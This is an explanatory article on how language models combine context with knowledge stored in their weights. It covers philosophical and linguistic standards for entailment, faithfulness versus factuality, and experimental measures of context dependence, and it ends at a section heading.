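# How language models handle context-dependent and context-independent claims

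## Context-dependent claims, context-independent claims and the two sources of an answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use such models to answer questions, often with material attached, such as a contract, a news report, the conversation so far or a half-written story. Some claims are true regardless of this material. Sound cannot travel through a vacuum, and no contract or story changes that. Other claims depend on it entirely. To judge whether "the bridge closed in May" is true, one has to know which bridge and which year, and may need a report that only the user has. A model can err by abandoning basic physics because a document contradicts it, or by ignoring the document and repeating what was common in its training data.

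### How one answer comes from two sources

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and further operations transform the result. Numbers called weights determine what all these operations do. Training sets the weights in advance, using a very large body of text, and they normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the input and runs the whole process again. In symbols, each step computes

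P(next token | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ ; θ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens so far and θ stands for the weights.

The x's are the context, which is everything the model receives when it answers, including instructions, documents, earlier conversation and the question itself. The weights hold the background knowledge, which the model learned in training. Papers usually call this parametric knowledge or memory, because weights are also called parameters. Augenstein (2026) makes the same distinction in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *DisentQA* that "knowledge" is a loose word for numbers in a network, but it is now the standard term in the field.

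A language model computes the probabilities for its next word from both its weights and its context. If a user asks for the capital of France with no document attached, the weights alone put most of the probability on "Paris". If the user attaches a document containing the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the most probable word is again "Paris". The distribution doesn't show how much of that probability came from the weights and how much from the document. There may be no clean split between the two, because the model needs its trained weights to interpret the document.

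In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave nine model variants passages from Wikipedia, half of them old enough to have been in the training data and half too recent, and tried to tell the halves apart. Methods that used only the probability of the passage's words scored just 0.55 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing the model's internal activity with and without the passage raised the score to between 0.71 and 0.95. The comparison detects whether a passage was in the training data, which makes recall possible, but Yu and colleagues state that it does not show that any particular answer came from recall.

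One can also ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context or Knowledge* with four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. When a model answered "Paris" and the prompt contained a supporting document, it named the document as its source. When the document was irrelevant, it gave the same answer but named its own knowledge. The experimenters then copied the stored internal state of the question and answer from one run into another in which both were worded identically. In every case that qualified for the test, the reported source switched to match the transplanted state, although the document and the answer did not change. So processing a question leaves a trace related to the source. Afendulev and colleagues do not take this trace to be a single discrete label, and they leave open whether it records that a document was available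 or that the model used it.

With the right training examples, a model can learn to label its answers by source. Aharoni and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model to give two answers at once, one from the passage and one from memory. One training question asks which country borders both Belarus and Romania. Its passage has "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine", so the model should give Brazil as the passage's answer and Ukraine as its own. After training on altered, empty and irrelevant passages, the model gave the same answer twice for only 18% of the altered passages in the test. A version trained without altered passages did so almost every time.

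The cause of an answer is hard to observe, so some researchers define the two sources by the text alone. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) counts output as contextual knowledge if the input entails it, and as parametric knowledge otherwise. By that rule, "Paris" is contextual whenever the document contains it, even if the model would have written "Paris" anyway. The rule is easy to apply, but it only measures agreement with the context, which doesn't show that the model used it.

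### Claims with a fixed truth value

The ideal context-independent claim is what the philosopher Quine called an eternal sentence in *Word and Object* (1960), meaning one whose truth value "stays fixed through time and from speaker to speaker". "The door is open" is not eternal, because it can be true of one door at noon and false of another at midnight. A speaker can make it eternal by describing the door fully and adding a date and clock time. Theoretical sentences in science tend to be eternal, but so are reports of single events that specify the time, place and people. Quine also noticed that when people change their verdict on an eternal sentence, they say they were wrong, not that the sentence used to be true.

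A context-independent claim likewise keeps the same truth value whatever text or conversation precedes it. A context-dependent claim is one whose meaning or truth nobody can settle without a particular text, time, place, speaker or supposition. The definitions overlap when a claim's truth is fixed but finding it out depends on context. For example, a sentence that gives the full name of a bridge and the exact date of its closure is eternal by Quine's standard, but a model whose training data didn't include the fact cannot judge the sentence without the report of the closure.

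Experimenters use a looser standard than Quine's. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, wrote sets of yes/no questions that they expected to be context-independent, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and "Are you a large language model?" Only the first meets Quine's standard, because "you" in the second refers to whoever receives the question.

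Google's Gemma 3 27B showed the difference in at least one experiment. With nothing else in the context, it correctly answered 99% of general factual questions and 90% of questions about its identity. When the experimenters replayed a long conversation in which an AI ends up describing itself as a god, its accuracy fell to 95% on general facts and 63% on identity. After a different conversation, about consciousness, the identity score was 87%, so much of the drop was probably due to the particular role-play.

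A model's answer to a claim can also change while the claim's truth value stays fixed. When the user announced "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers, the same model's accuracy on general facts fell to 12% because it mostly did as the user asked.

### Four ways in which a claim can depend on context

A claim's meaning can depend on context, because words such as "today", "here" and "the president" refer to nothing definite without a time, a place or a speaker. *SituatedQA* (2021), a question-answering dataset, pairs each question with a date or a location and defines the right answer as the one that would be correct at that time or in that place. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) collects cases where older datasets ignored this dependence on context. One dataset of Google searches asks which city hosts the next Winter Olympics and gives "Beijing"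 as the reference answer. By 2025 the right answer was Milan, which itself stopped being correct in February 2026.

Context can instead supply evidence for or against a claim whose meaning is already clear. For example, a laboratory report can support or contradict a claim about a named patient's blood on a given day. The claim is still about the world, so the report may be wrong, and a better source can correct it.

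A text can also set up its own world, as a novel or a question that begins "suppose that" does. What the text states about that world is true there because the text states it. A fairy tale is therefore not wrong about its own dragon, although a news report of a dragon can be.

A claim may also be about the context itself, as in "according to the passage, the bridge closed in May". This claim is true if the passage states or implies that the bridge closed in May, whether or not it actually did. This differs from using the passage as evidence about the bridge, where the right answer would change if the passage were mistaken.

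Whether the sentence "The capital is Bonn" is true depends on which country and date it refers to. Bonn was the capital of West Germany in 1980, and Berlin has been the capital of reunified Germany since 1990.

| What the model receives | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No document | Is it true that the capital is Bonn? | That depends on the country and the date. Bonn was West Germany's capital; Germany's capital is now Berlin. |
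| A West German newspaper from 1980 containing the sentence | Was the sentence true when the paper came out? | Yes |
| The same newspaper | What is Germany's capital today? | Berlin |
| A novel set in a present-day Germany that never reunified, with Bonn as the western capital | What is the western capital in the novel? | Bonn |
| A 2026 travel leaflet that wrongly gives Bonn as Germany's capital | According to the leaflet, what is the capital? | Bonn |
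| The same leaflet | Is the leaflet right? | No, the capital is Berlin |

The newspaper's date and place of publication determine which country's capital the sentence is about. The same sentence in an East German paper that morning would have been false of East Germany. The newspaper's content is also evidence that Bonn was the capital. A model with good background knowledge doesn't need that evidence, because its weights already store the fact, but it would need the newspaper's content to learn about roadworks in a side street reported on the same page.

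With the leaflet in the context, the answer "Bonn" is faithful to the text but not factual. The table omits a harder case, in which the user attaches the leaflet and asks only, "What is the capital of Germany?" If the question is about the world, the answer is Berlin, preferably with a note that the leaflet is wrong. But instructions are also part of the context, and they can turn a question about the world into a question about a document. In experiments by Afendulev and colleagues, one document contained the sentence "The capital of France is Tokyo", and the expected answer was "Tokyo" because the instructions told the model to use a relevant document even when it contradicted the model's own knowledge. Without such an instruction, the model has to guess which kind of question the user meant.

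### Where the line gets hard to draw

Many scientific claims hold only under conditions that usually go unstated. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level, and at roughly 70 °C on the summit of Everest. A sentence about its boiling point becomes eternal if it includes the air pressure. Otherwise the reader has to supply the pressure, usually by assuming normal conditions. Quine's own example of a sentence that is "true for good", "Copper oxide is green", has a similar problem because it doesn't specify which oxide it means. Of the two common copper oxides, one is black and the other is red, and the green coating on old copper roofs consists of other compounds. Specifying either oxide fixes the sentence's truth value but makes the sentence false. An eternal sentence is therefore not necessarily true, or something a model should have learned.

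Laws vary by country and by year. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) discuss a question about what it is illegal to do to a flag in the US. It comes from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the reference answer is that nothing is illegal. The question gives the country but no date, and legislatures and courts can change the law. Calvo Figueras and colleagues therefore class it as dependent on both place and time, and contrast it with a universal question about why chameleons change colour. They use an earlier classification of the test's 817 questions, in which only 288 are universal. Models did better on the universal questions, but the two groups also differ in subject matter, so context may not be the only reason.

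General facts can also go out of date, sometimes because the world changes and sometimes because the vocabulary does. One dataset gives Nigeria as the largest economy in Africa, but Pletenev and colleagues note that by 2025 the answer was South Africa. *Word and Object* uses nine as the number of major planets, which was the standard count in 1960. Astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, and the count became eight, although the planets themselves had not changed. Whether the old sentence was wrong, or was right in the language of its day, depends partly on how one describes the change. Augenstein distinguishes static facts from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, whose answer varies with the viewpoint of the person giving it.

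It seems best to treat context-independence as a matter of degree, even though Quine's definition of an eternal sentence is strict. Ordinary sentences differ in how much someone would have to add to make them eternal, and in how long they stay true if nobody adds anything. Quine saw a similar gradation among sentences on which people keep a standing opinion. A speaker may need to reconsider "The crocuses are out" once a year and "*The Times* has come" every day, and such sentences "grade off" towards ones like "His face is dirty", which the speaker has to check each time.

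Models also differ in which questions they need evidence to answer. A large model may have a fact about a minor river in its weights that a small model lacks. A model can also answer some questions about a text without being given the text. It can use background knowledge to answer whether the prince dies in *Hamlet*, but it needs the text to answer the same question about a user's unpublished play.

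Datasets need yes-or-no labels, however, so their builders have to choose a cutoff. Pletenev and colleagues had linguists label questions as "evergreen" if the answer stays the same, or "mutable" if it could change. For validation, they used questions from an older dataset that distinguished fast-changing from slow-changing answers, and merged those two classes into "mutable".

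## What a text establishes and what a reader adds to it

Judging a claim about a text requires a standard for when the text establishes the claim. A police report stating that divers recovered a driver's body from the river establishes that the driver died, even without using the word "died". It doesn't establish that the driver drowned, because the crash may have been fatal. Both judgments rely partly on knowledge the report doesn't state, such as what people mean by recovering a body. Standards differ in how much of this knowledge a reader may use.

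### Strict entailment

The narrowest standard comes from logic. A text T strictly entails a claim H if T cannot be true while H is false:

T ⊨ H if and only if H is true in every possible world in which T is true

"John bought a novel" strictly entails "John bought a book", because every novel is a book. But *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) shows that strict entailment is both too broad and too narrow as a test of what a text establishes. A self-contradictory text is true in no possible world, so it strictly entails every claim. A few axioms strictly entail a theorem that takes a hundred steps to prove, but a list of the axioms wouldn't help a user who asked whether the theorem was true. Yet "There are Algerians in Paris" doesn't strictly entail "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could have belonged to another country.

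If a text strictly entails a claim, adding more text doesn't change that, whereas ordinary readers revise their conclusions as they go. Korman and colleagues take an example from the children's book *The Giving Tree*. A reader who stops at "And the tree was happy" may conclude that the tree was happy, but the next sentence, "But not really," gives them reason to revise that conclusion.

### What a typical reader would infer

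Researchers who build language software have mostly used a looser standard, which they call textual entailment. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) describes a competition in which programs received pairs of short texts, T and H, and had to decide whether T entailed H. The paper defines T as entailing H if people who read T would normally conclude that H is "most likely true". One text in the competition mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal, and the annotators accepted that the cardinal died in 1993, although in theory he could have been wounded that May and died the following year.

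The definition assumes common background knowledge. Dagan and colleagues told annotators to assume that a company has a CEO and that a CEO is an employee, but did not let them assume anything as specific as the $1.63 billion Yahoo paid to buy Overture.

For a later round, the *RTE-5 Main Task Guidelines* (2009) from NIST, the US standards institute, added that annotators must judge by the text and common knowledge together, never by common knowledge alone. In the example, a text describes the recovery of a space capsule on the 30th anniversary of the first moon landing, and the claim is that people first touched the moon in 1969. Most readers know this is true, but the correct label is "unknown". The text gives the year of the capsule's flight, 1961, but not the year of its recovery, so readers can't work out the year of the landing from it.

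*The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* puts the condition more strongly, requiring that knowledge alone must not entail the claim. Taken literally, this would mean that a text containing the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" does not entail that Paris is the capital of France, because everybody already knows it. The 2009 wording avoids this problem by restricting the grounds for a judgment without restricting what the reader already knows.

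People applying the definition did not always agree. In the first competition, two annotators gave the same verdict on roughly 80% of pairs. Dagan and colleagues discarded the rest, then removed another 13% of the original pairs as potentially controversial. Other teams who later judged the remaining pairs agreed with the official labels 91% to 96% of the time, but this filtering had already removed about a third of the original pairs, including the most disputable ones.

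Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what readers know. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) separates commonsense knowledge, which nearly everyone shares, from common knowledge, which varies by region and culture. Korman and colleagues build this variation into their definition of entailment. They also base it on what a reader would be *justified* in inferring rather than what a reader *would* infer. Someone who reads that Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath won't normally think about whether he has a morbid fear of bathing, but would be justified in ruling it out. In their final version, a text T entails a hypothesis H relative to a group of readers if a typical member of the group would be justified in inferring H from T. "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" therefore entails "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand" for New Zealanders, but not for people who have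 never heard of Tauranga.

### The dispute over world knowledge

The linguists Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected in 2005 that the competition lumped different kinds of inference together. They distinguished strict entailments from two kinds of implicature, which is something a speaker conveys beyond what the sentence strictly claims. A conventional implicature comes from a particular word, as "even" in "even Bill passed" conveys that Bill was an unlikely candidate. A conversational implicature comes from the assumption that speakers are being helpful, as "most of the passengers survived" suggests that some died. World knowledge was a further category, much less clearly defined, and they thought some of the competition's pairs fit none of these categories.

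In *Robust Textual Inference* (2006), the computer scientist Christopher Manning described the task as drawing the conclusions a human would draw from a text, using whatever common sense that takes. This is useful in practice, for example in customer support. A customer who complains that a music player skips during playback has evidently set it up and can hear it, and a support program should infer this regardless of how a linguist would classify the inference.

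In one pair from the competition, the text calls Yemen an "Arab, Islamic and independent sovereign state", and the annotators accepted the conclusion that Yemen's national language is Arabic. Most people would infer this, and it is true, but the inference relies on a generalisation about Arab states that doesn't always hold. Somalia belongs to the Arab League, and its first official language is Somali. A program that answers correctly may have reasoned from the word "Arab", or it may already have stored the fact about Yemen.

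Manning's standard is better for building a useful assistant, but the distinctions that Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch asked for are indispensable for finding out whether an answer came from the context or from background knowledge, because the single label "entailed" covers both cases. The two approaches can also coexist. By 2007 all three linguists were on the team behind *Precision-focused Textual Inference* (Bobrow, Condoravdi and colleagues, 2007), which entered a strict and a looser version of one system in the same competition. Researchers still make a similar distinction. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts the explanations people give for their verdicts into those that rely only on the wording and those that need world knowledge, such as the fact that fire is hot.

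### Truth in fiction

Even in fiction, the text alone does not settle what is true. Sherlock Holmes has two kidneys, although the stories never state this. David Lewis's *Truth in fiction* (1978) explains why. Lewis starts with the possible worlds in which somebody tells the story as known fact. A claim is true in the story if it is true in the ones that otherwise differ least from a chosen background. Nothing in the stories requires Holmes to have unusual anatomy, so in the closest worlds he has the usual two kidneys.

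Lewis offered two possible backgrounds, the real world and the world as the story's original community believed it to be, and they can give different results. Holmes concludes in one case that a Russell's viper climbed a rope to reach its victim, but real Russell's vipers can't climb ropes, as Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) recounts. With the real world as background, Holmes was wrong and the snake must have arrived some other way. Lewis points out that the story never quite confirms Holmes's explanation. With the community's beliefs as background, Holmes is right if Conan Doyle's readers generally believed that vipers could climb ropes.

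In a textbook from 1960, "all the planets" includes Pluto, so a reader who applies today's definition misreads it. A language model has the same problem when its training data reflect a different period from the document it is reading.

*Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (Lewis, 1983) discusses stories that contradict themselves. Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. Lewis came to prefer a method that divides an inconsistent text into consistent fragments and counts a claim as true in the whole if it is true in at least one of them. By this method, it is true in the stories that Watson was wounded in the shoulder and true that he was wounded in the leg, but not that he was wounded in both, because no single fragment gives him two wounds. This also seems a sensible way to report conflicting documents. If one witness reports a red car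 and another reports a blue one, a summary shouldn't conclude that there were two cars.

### Faithfulness and factuality

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied context, and factual if it agrees with the real world. Here, an answer agrees with the context only if the context supports it, so a statement the context doesn't address counts as unfaithful. Research papers use these terms differently, so *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) keeps each paper's own terms.

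Suppose a travel leaflet contains one sentence, "Bonn, the capital of Germany, lies on the Rhine." A summary of it could then contain any of these statements:

| | Factual | Not factual |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Bonn lies on the Rhine. | Bonn is the capital of Germany. |
| **Not faithful** | Beethoven was born in Bonn. | Bonn lies on the Baltic coast. |

The statement about Beethoven is the most troublesome for anyone checking whether a model respects its context. A fact-checker would pass it because Beethoven was born in Bonn, but that fact isn't in the leaflet. Readers usually assume that everything in a summary comes from the source, so the statement would mislead them about what the leaflet contains.

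Researchers on summarisation call any content that the source doesn't support a hallucination, even if it is true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which garble information from the source, and extrinsic ones, which add information that the source doesn't contain. Their example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article never mentions the year of the election, but one model correctly added "2016" to its summary, as did the BBC journalist. In the same sentence, the model called the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and wrote that he was running for Labour.

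Maynez and colleagues had three people check one-sentence summaries that four models and the BBC's journalists had written for 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Most of these were extrinsic, meaning that they added information not found in the article, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Maynez and colleagues would still allow true additions, arguing that good human summarisers also draw on what they know.

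Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found many more true additions. They examined 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries written by BART, a newer model. The articles supported 1,921. Of the items that added information, 441 were true and 421 were false or couldn't be confirmed online. The two studies count different units, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but better models probably explain some of the difference. Maynez and colleagues had already found that models with extensive prior training made the largest share of true additions.

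In one of BART's summaries, "Mr Juncker" in the article became "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Cao and colleagues consider this helpful. They built a detector to separate such additions from false ones, using two probabilities for each item e, where c is the rest of the summary and S is the source article:

prior = P(e | c)  and  posterior = P(e | c, S)

One detector uses the idea that if an item is an error, access to the article should do little to raise its probability. It classified items as factual or not with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for checking whether the item appeared in the article. Both methods were about 93% accurate at deciding whether the article supported an item, with the detector slightly ahead. So, at least for names and dates, it is fairly easy to spot unsupported items but harder to tell which of them are true.

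### Should a model answer from the text alone?

Many systems that answer questions from documents are instructed to use only those documents, and grounding benchmarks measure whether they comply.

1. Someone who attaches a text and asks about it wants to know what the text establishes.
2. Unless the answer indicates otherwise, that person will assume that everything in it comes from the text.
3. Statements from background knowledge may be false, out of date or about a different person with the same name, and the answer alone won't reveal this.
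4. A model that uses nothing except the text makes no such statements.
5. Therefore, the model should use nothing except the text.

Premise 1 holds for summaries and for questions about what a contract requires. It fails when the user wants to know about the world and offers the document only as evidence. Premise 2 is plausible, but it also suggests that a model can add information if it labels the addition as its own, because then the addition doesn't mislead anyone. The figures from Maynez and Cao support premise 3, although they come from very old models, and current models have far more knowledge. But that knowledge helps less when a document contains private or recent information that wasn't in any model's training data, which is often why people attach one.

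Premise 4 describes a model that cannot exist, because no reader, human or machine, can understand a text without background knowledge. Understanding even short news items takes more than vocabulary. *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?* (2018) lists a pair of texts in which the reader has to infer "a river overflows its banks" from "a river floods". People make this inference effortlessly, but it was hard for the software of the time.

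This objection shows that the conclusion is wrong as worded, but it doesn't justify every addition. A reader needs to know what floods are to understand a text about one, but doesn't need to know who won the 2016 election in London to understand a text about Goldsmith's nomination. The argument therefore supports a narrower rule for questions about a text, which is that a model may use background knowledge to interpret the text but not to add to its particular facts or overturn them. Interpretation includes the meanings of words, what names refer to, arithmetic, and generalities such as that companies have CEOs. Particular facts are who did what, when, where and for how much. A model can still mention a particular fact from memory if it makes clear that the text doesn't contain it.

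The rule is stricter than Lewis's account of fiction. Lewis also keeps the text fixed and lets the background fill the gaps, but he lets it supply any number of particulars about Victorian London. This is harmless in a detective story, but adding a plausible detail from outside the record to a medical summary could injure someone.

Phil Rudd of Tauranga is a difficult case for the rule. The text doesn't contain the particular fact that Tauranga is in New Zealand. But this fact only identifies the place named and adds nothing else to Rudd's biography, so it seems fair to treat it as interpretation. A model can show this step by answering that Rudd is from Tauranga, which is in New Zealand. The reading of the name must also fit the context, since "Paris" in a local newspaper from Texas may well be the town in Texas.

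Adding Juncker's title is riskier than adding his first name, although both tell the reader who he is. The first name only identifies him, provided that the article makes clear which Juncker it means, whereas the title is true only while he holds the office. Juncker was prime minister of Luxembourg until 2013 and became President of the European Commission in 2014, so adding "President of the European Commission" to a summary of a 2010 article would be false. Under the rule, the model should leave the title out or mark it as an addition. This makes the summary slightly clumsier than one a journalist would write, and Cao and colleagues would presumably think the rule isn't worth it.

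Suppose a council report gives 31 June as the date a bridge closed. A reader may use general knowledge to interpret a text, and the fact that June has thirty days proves that the report contains a mistake. But it doesn't show the correct date, which could be 30 June, 1 July or 31 July. A model that writes "30 June" without mentioning the error has replaced a detail in the text with a guess. It should answer that the report gives 31 June, which isn't a real date. If another page records that the last bus crossed the bridge on the evening of 30 July, the model can add that 31 July is the most likely date, because the text supports that correction.

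## How experiments test whether an answer depends on its context

A single correct answer rarely shows whether a model used the passage in its context. Experimenters therefore ask the same question several times and change only the passage. If the answer changes, the passage probably affected it, but how to interpret this depends on what they changed.

### Changing the passage while keeping the question

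Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Slovenia?" and the passage reads: "Slovenia has about two million people. Its capital is Ljubljana. The country joined the European Union in 2004." The model has instructions to answer only from the passage if there is one, and to say so if the passage doesn't answer the question.

| Passage | Answer that follows the instructions | What the comparison isolates |
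|---|---|---|
| None | Ljubljana | What the model answers from background knowledge |
| The original | Ljubljana | Whether evidence helps a model that lacked the fact |
| The original with "Maribor" in place of "Ljubljana" | Maribor | Whether that one name determines the answer |
| A fluent article arguing that Maribor is the capital | Maribor | Whether a model that resisted the swap needed more convincing text |
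| Tide times for a Canadian harbour | The passage doesn't say | The effect of having any extra text at all |
| The Maribor passage with its words in random order | The passage doesn't say | Whether the model needs a statement or just picks up a city's name |
| The original without its second sentence | The passage doesn't say | Whether the answer depended on that sentence |

Experimenters first need to record the model's closed-book answer, which is the answer it gives without a passage. If that answer is "Ljubljana" and the model answers "Maribor" after reading a passage edited to name Maribor as Slovenia's capital, the passage changed its answer. If its closed-book answer was already "Maribor", the passage may have had no effect, and there was no context-memory conflict to test. Likewise, the original passage can improve accuracy only on questions the model got wrong without it. Experimenters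 should ask the closed-book question in a separate conversation, because otherwise the model's first answer would be part of the context for its second.

Swapping one name keeps the passage's length, style and subject the same. If the program always picks the most probable token, any change in the answer must come from the swap. If it samples tokens at random, answers can vary between runs of the same passage, so the experimenter has to run each version several times. Swaps work less well in long articles, which may contain other clues to the original name. For example, an article that calls Maribor the capital may still put the government buildings beside the Ljubljanica river, and a model may respond to that clue.

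A fluent contrary article avoids such leftovers, but it changes several things at once. It is usually longer, repeats the false claim and includes reasons for it. It can also present the claim as a recent change. If the article reports that parliament moved the capital from Ljubljana to Maribor last month, it doesn't contradict what the model learned, because Ljubljana was still the capital at the time of training.

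Deleting the second sentence has a different weakness, because most models could still answer "Ljubljana" from background knowledge. That would break the instructions, but it wouldn't show that the model ignored the sentence when it was there. Using an invented country solves this problem because the model has nothing to recall. If it still names a particular city after the deletion, it is guessing.

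### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is the difference between a model's accuracy with and without passages. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right without passages and 80 with them. The difference of 20 percentage points doesn't show how many answers changed. With the passages, 20 wrong answers may have become right and no right ones wrong, or 35 may have become right and 15 wrong. When the passages are altered, the experimenter also has to define accuracy, because "Maribor" matches the passage but is factually wrong.

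The context-following rate is the share of conflict cases in which the model gives the passage's answer. If a model gives the passage's answer in 55 of 100 conflict cases, its closed-book answer in 30 and neither in 15, its rate is 55%. The "neither" cases need their own category because a model that doesn't follow the passage may decline to answer or give a third answer instead of falling back on memory. Leaving these cases out of the total would raise the rate to about 65%. Automatic scoring can also misclassify answers. For example, a program that only looks for "Maribor" would count "The passage says Maribor, but the capital is Ljubljana" as following the passage.

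These rates ignore how confident the model was. A passage that changes an answer the model gave with 51% probability counts the same as one that changes an answer it gave with 99%. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, therefore measure how far the whole distribution of answers moves. For a passage c and a question q, the persuasion score is

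ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) ln [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers a. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.9 for Ljubljana and 0.1 for Maribor, and the altered passage moves these to 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is

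0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ −0.30 + 1.66 = 1.36 nats

A passage that changes nothing scores zero. The order matters, since a move from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.9, 0.1) gives only about 1.15 nats.

The susceptibility score describes the question. It is the average persuasion score over all passages, weighted by their probability:

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) ψ(c, q)

One measure of whether an answer depends on its context is the mutual information between the passage and the model's answer, which is how much knowing the passage reduces uncertainty about the answer. A score of zero means that the answer doesn't depend on the passage.

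Du and colleagues derive p(a | q) by averaging over possible contexts, rather than using the model's closed-book distribution. Suppose the closed-book distribution over two answers is (0.9, 0.1), and half of the passages leave it unchanged while the other half move it to (0.2, 0.8). The average is (0.55, 0.45), and the susceptibility is about 0.28 nats. Measured from the closed-book distribution instead, the mean divergence would be 0.68 nats. That figure is easier to interpret, as the distance from what the model would have answered unaided, but it is no longer mutual information. Comparing scores between papers therefore requires checking which starting point each one uses.

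Du and colleagues tested these scores on 122 kinds of question, such as those about capitals, with 50 real and 50 invented names for each. They used six versions of Pythia, a family of research models with up to 12 billion parameters. In every model, passages that mentioned the person or place in the question were significantly more persuasive than passages that didn't, for at least 95% of the open questions and at least 83% of the yes-or-no ones. In one model studied more closely, names that were common in the training data tended to have lower susceptibility scores.

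A passage can have a high persuasion score even if the model doesn't adopt its answer. If the Maribor passage made the model answer "Zagreb", the distribution would still change a lot. Du and colleagues tested whether passages scored higher when the model adopted their answer than when its answer stayed the same. The difference was significant for 59% of the open questions but only 34% of the yes-or-no questions.

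Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed a score that shows whether evidence moves a model's answer toward or away from the conclusion the evidence supports. They give a model a claim, with and without evidence, and record the probabilities of "True", "False" and "None". They divide each change in probability by the largest change possible in that direction, then count the result as positive if it agrees with the evidence and negative if it doesn't. The score is the average of the three results and ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose evidence against a claim moves "True" from 0.85 to 0.20, "False" from 0.10 to 0.70 and "None" from 0.05 to 0.10. The score is then about 0.46. A negative score means that the evidence moved the model away from the conclusion the evidence supported. Researchers make similar comparisons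 of a model's internal activations.

### Removing one needed example

It is harder to know what to delete when a question depends on several pieces of evidence. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) uses puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each puzzle gives phrases from an unfamiliar language with English translations, and contestants work out the rules and translate new phrases. The puzzles contain all the information needed to solve them, so in principle contestants don't need to know the language.

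Their Question Damage Score counts how many questions lose a word they need when one example disappears:

D(j) = the number of questions that need a word found in example j and in no other example

Majmudar and Filatova scored each example in 53 puzzles by how often the questions need words that appear in no other example. A question "needs" a word if the word appears in the question or its official answer. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient language of India, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"). Two questions need it, so that example scores 2. In 46 of the puzzles, at least one example scored above zero. They made two altered versions of each puzzle, one without its highest-scoring example and one without a randomly chosen example. They told three models to use only the puzzle and to answer "N/A" if it didn't contain enough information.

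The table gives the average share of answers that exactly matched the official ones, with abstentions counted as zero:

| Model | Full puzzle | Random example removed | Highest-scoring example removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.662 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.425 | 0.407 | 0.406 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.313 | 0.241 | 0.293 |

Only Gemini's drop from the full puzzle to the targeted version was statistically significant. Deleting one example usually damages only a few of a puzzle's questions, so the averages would have moved little in any case. Abstention is more informative. Across the 106 shortened puzzles, GPT-5.4 never abstained on one whose full version it had attempted. Gemini did so twice, both times after a targeted deletion. Claude did so 21 times, 11 after targeted deletions and 10 after random ones, so it wasn't responding specifically to the missing information.

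Majmudar and Filatova also had Gemini label which shortened puzzles were still solvable. In 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a version it had labeled unsolvable as on the original. On the Cherokee puzzle, it scored 0.70 on the original and 0.90 on the shortened version. Majmudar and Filatova suggest that the models may be recalling published answers, using prior knowledge of the language or inferring the missing information in some other way, but they don't claim to know which.

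At least some of these cases have a simpler explanation. The word *hoti* also appears in one of the questions, which gives the Pali sentence *rājo gāmassa devo hoti* to translate. The puzzle includes the words for king, village and god, so a solver can guess that the sentence means "The king is the god of the village", and then use *hoti* in the other damaged question. Gemini's score on this puzzle was the same with and without the deleted example. In one of the other ties, it scored zero both times.

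Random variation may explain some of the improvements, because each model attempted each version only once. On a puzzle about the language Ulwa, Gemini's score fell from 1.00 to 0.60 after a deletion that it had judged harmless. A rise of 0.20 on the Cherokee puzzle is therefore weak evidence of recall. Comparing the two versions is still a good method, since they differ in only one example, but it needs repeated runs and a check that the deleted word doesn't appear elsewhere in the prompt.

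### Benchmarks that separate faithfulness from factuality

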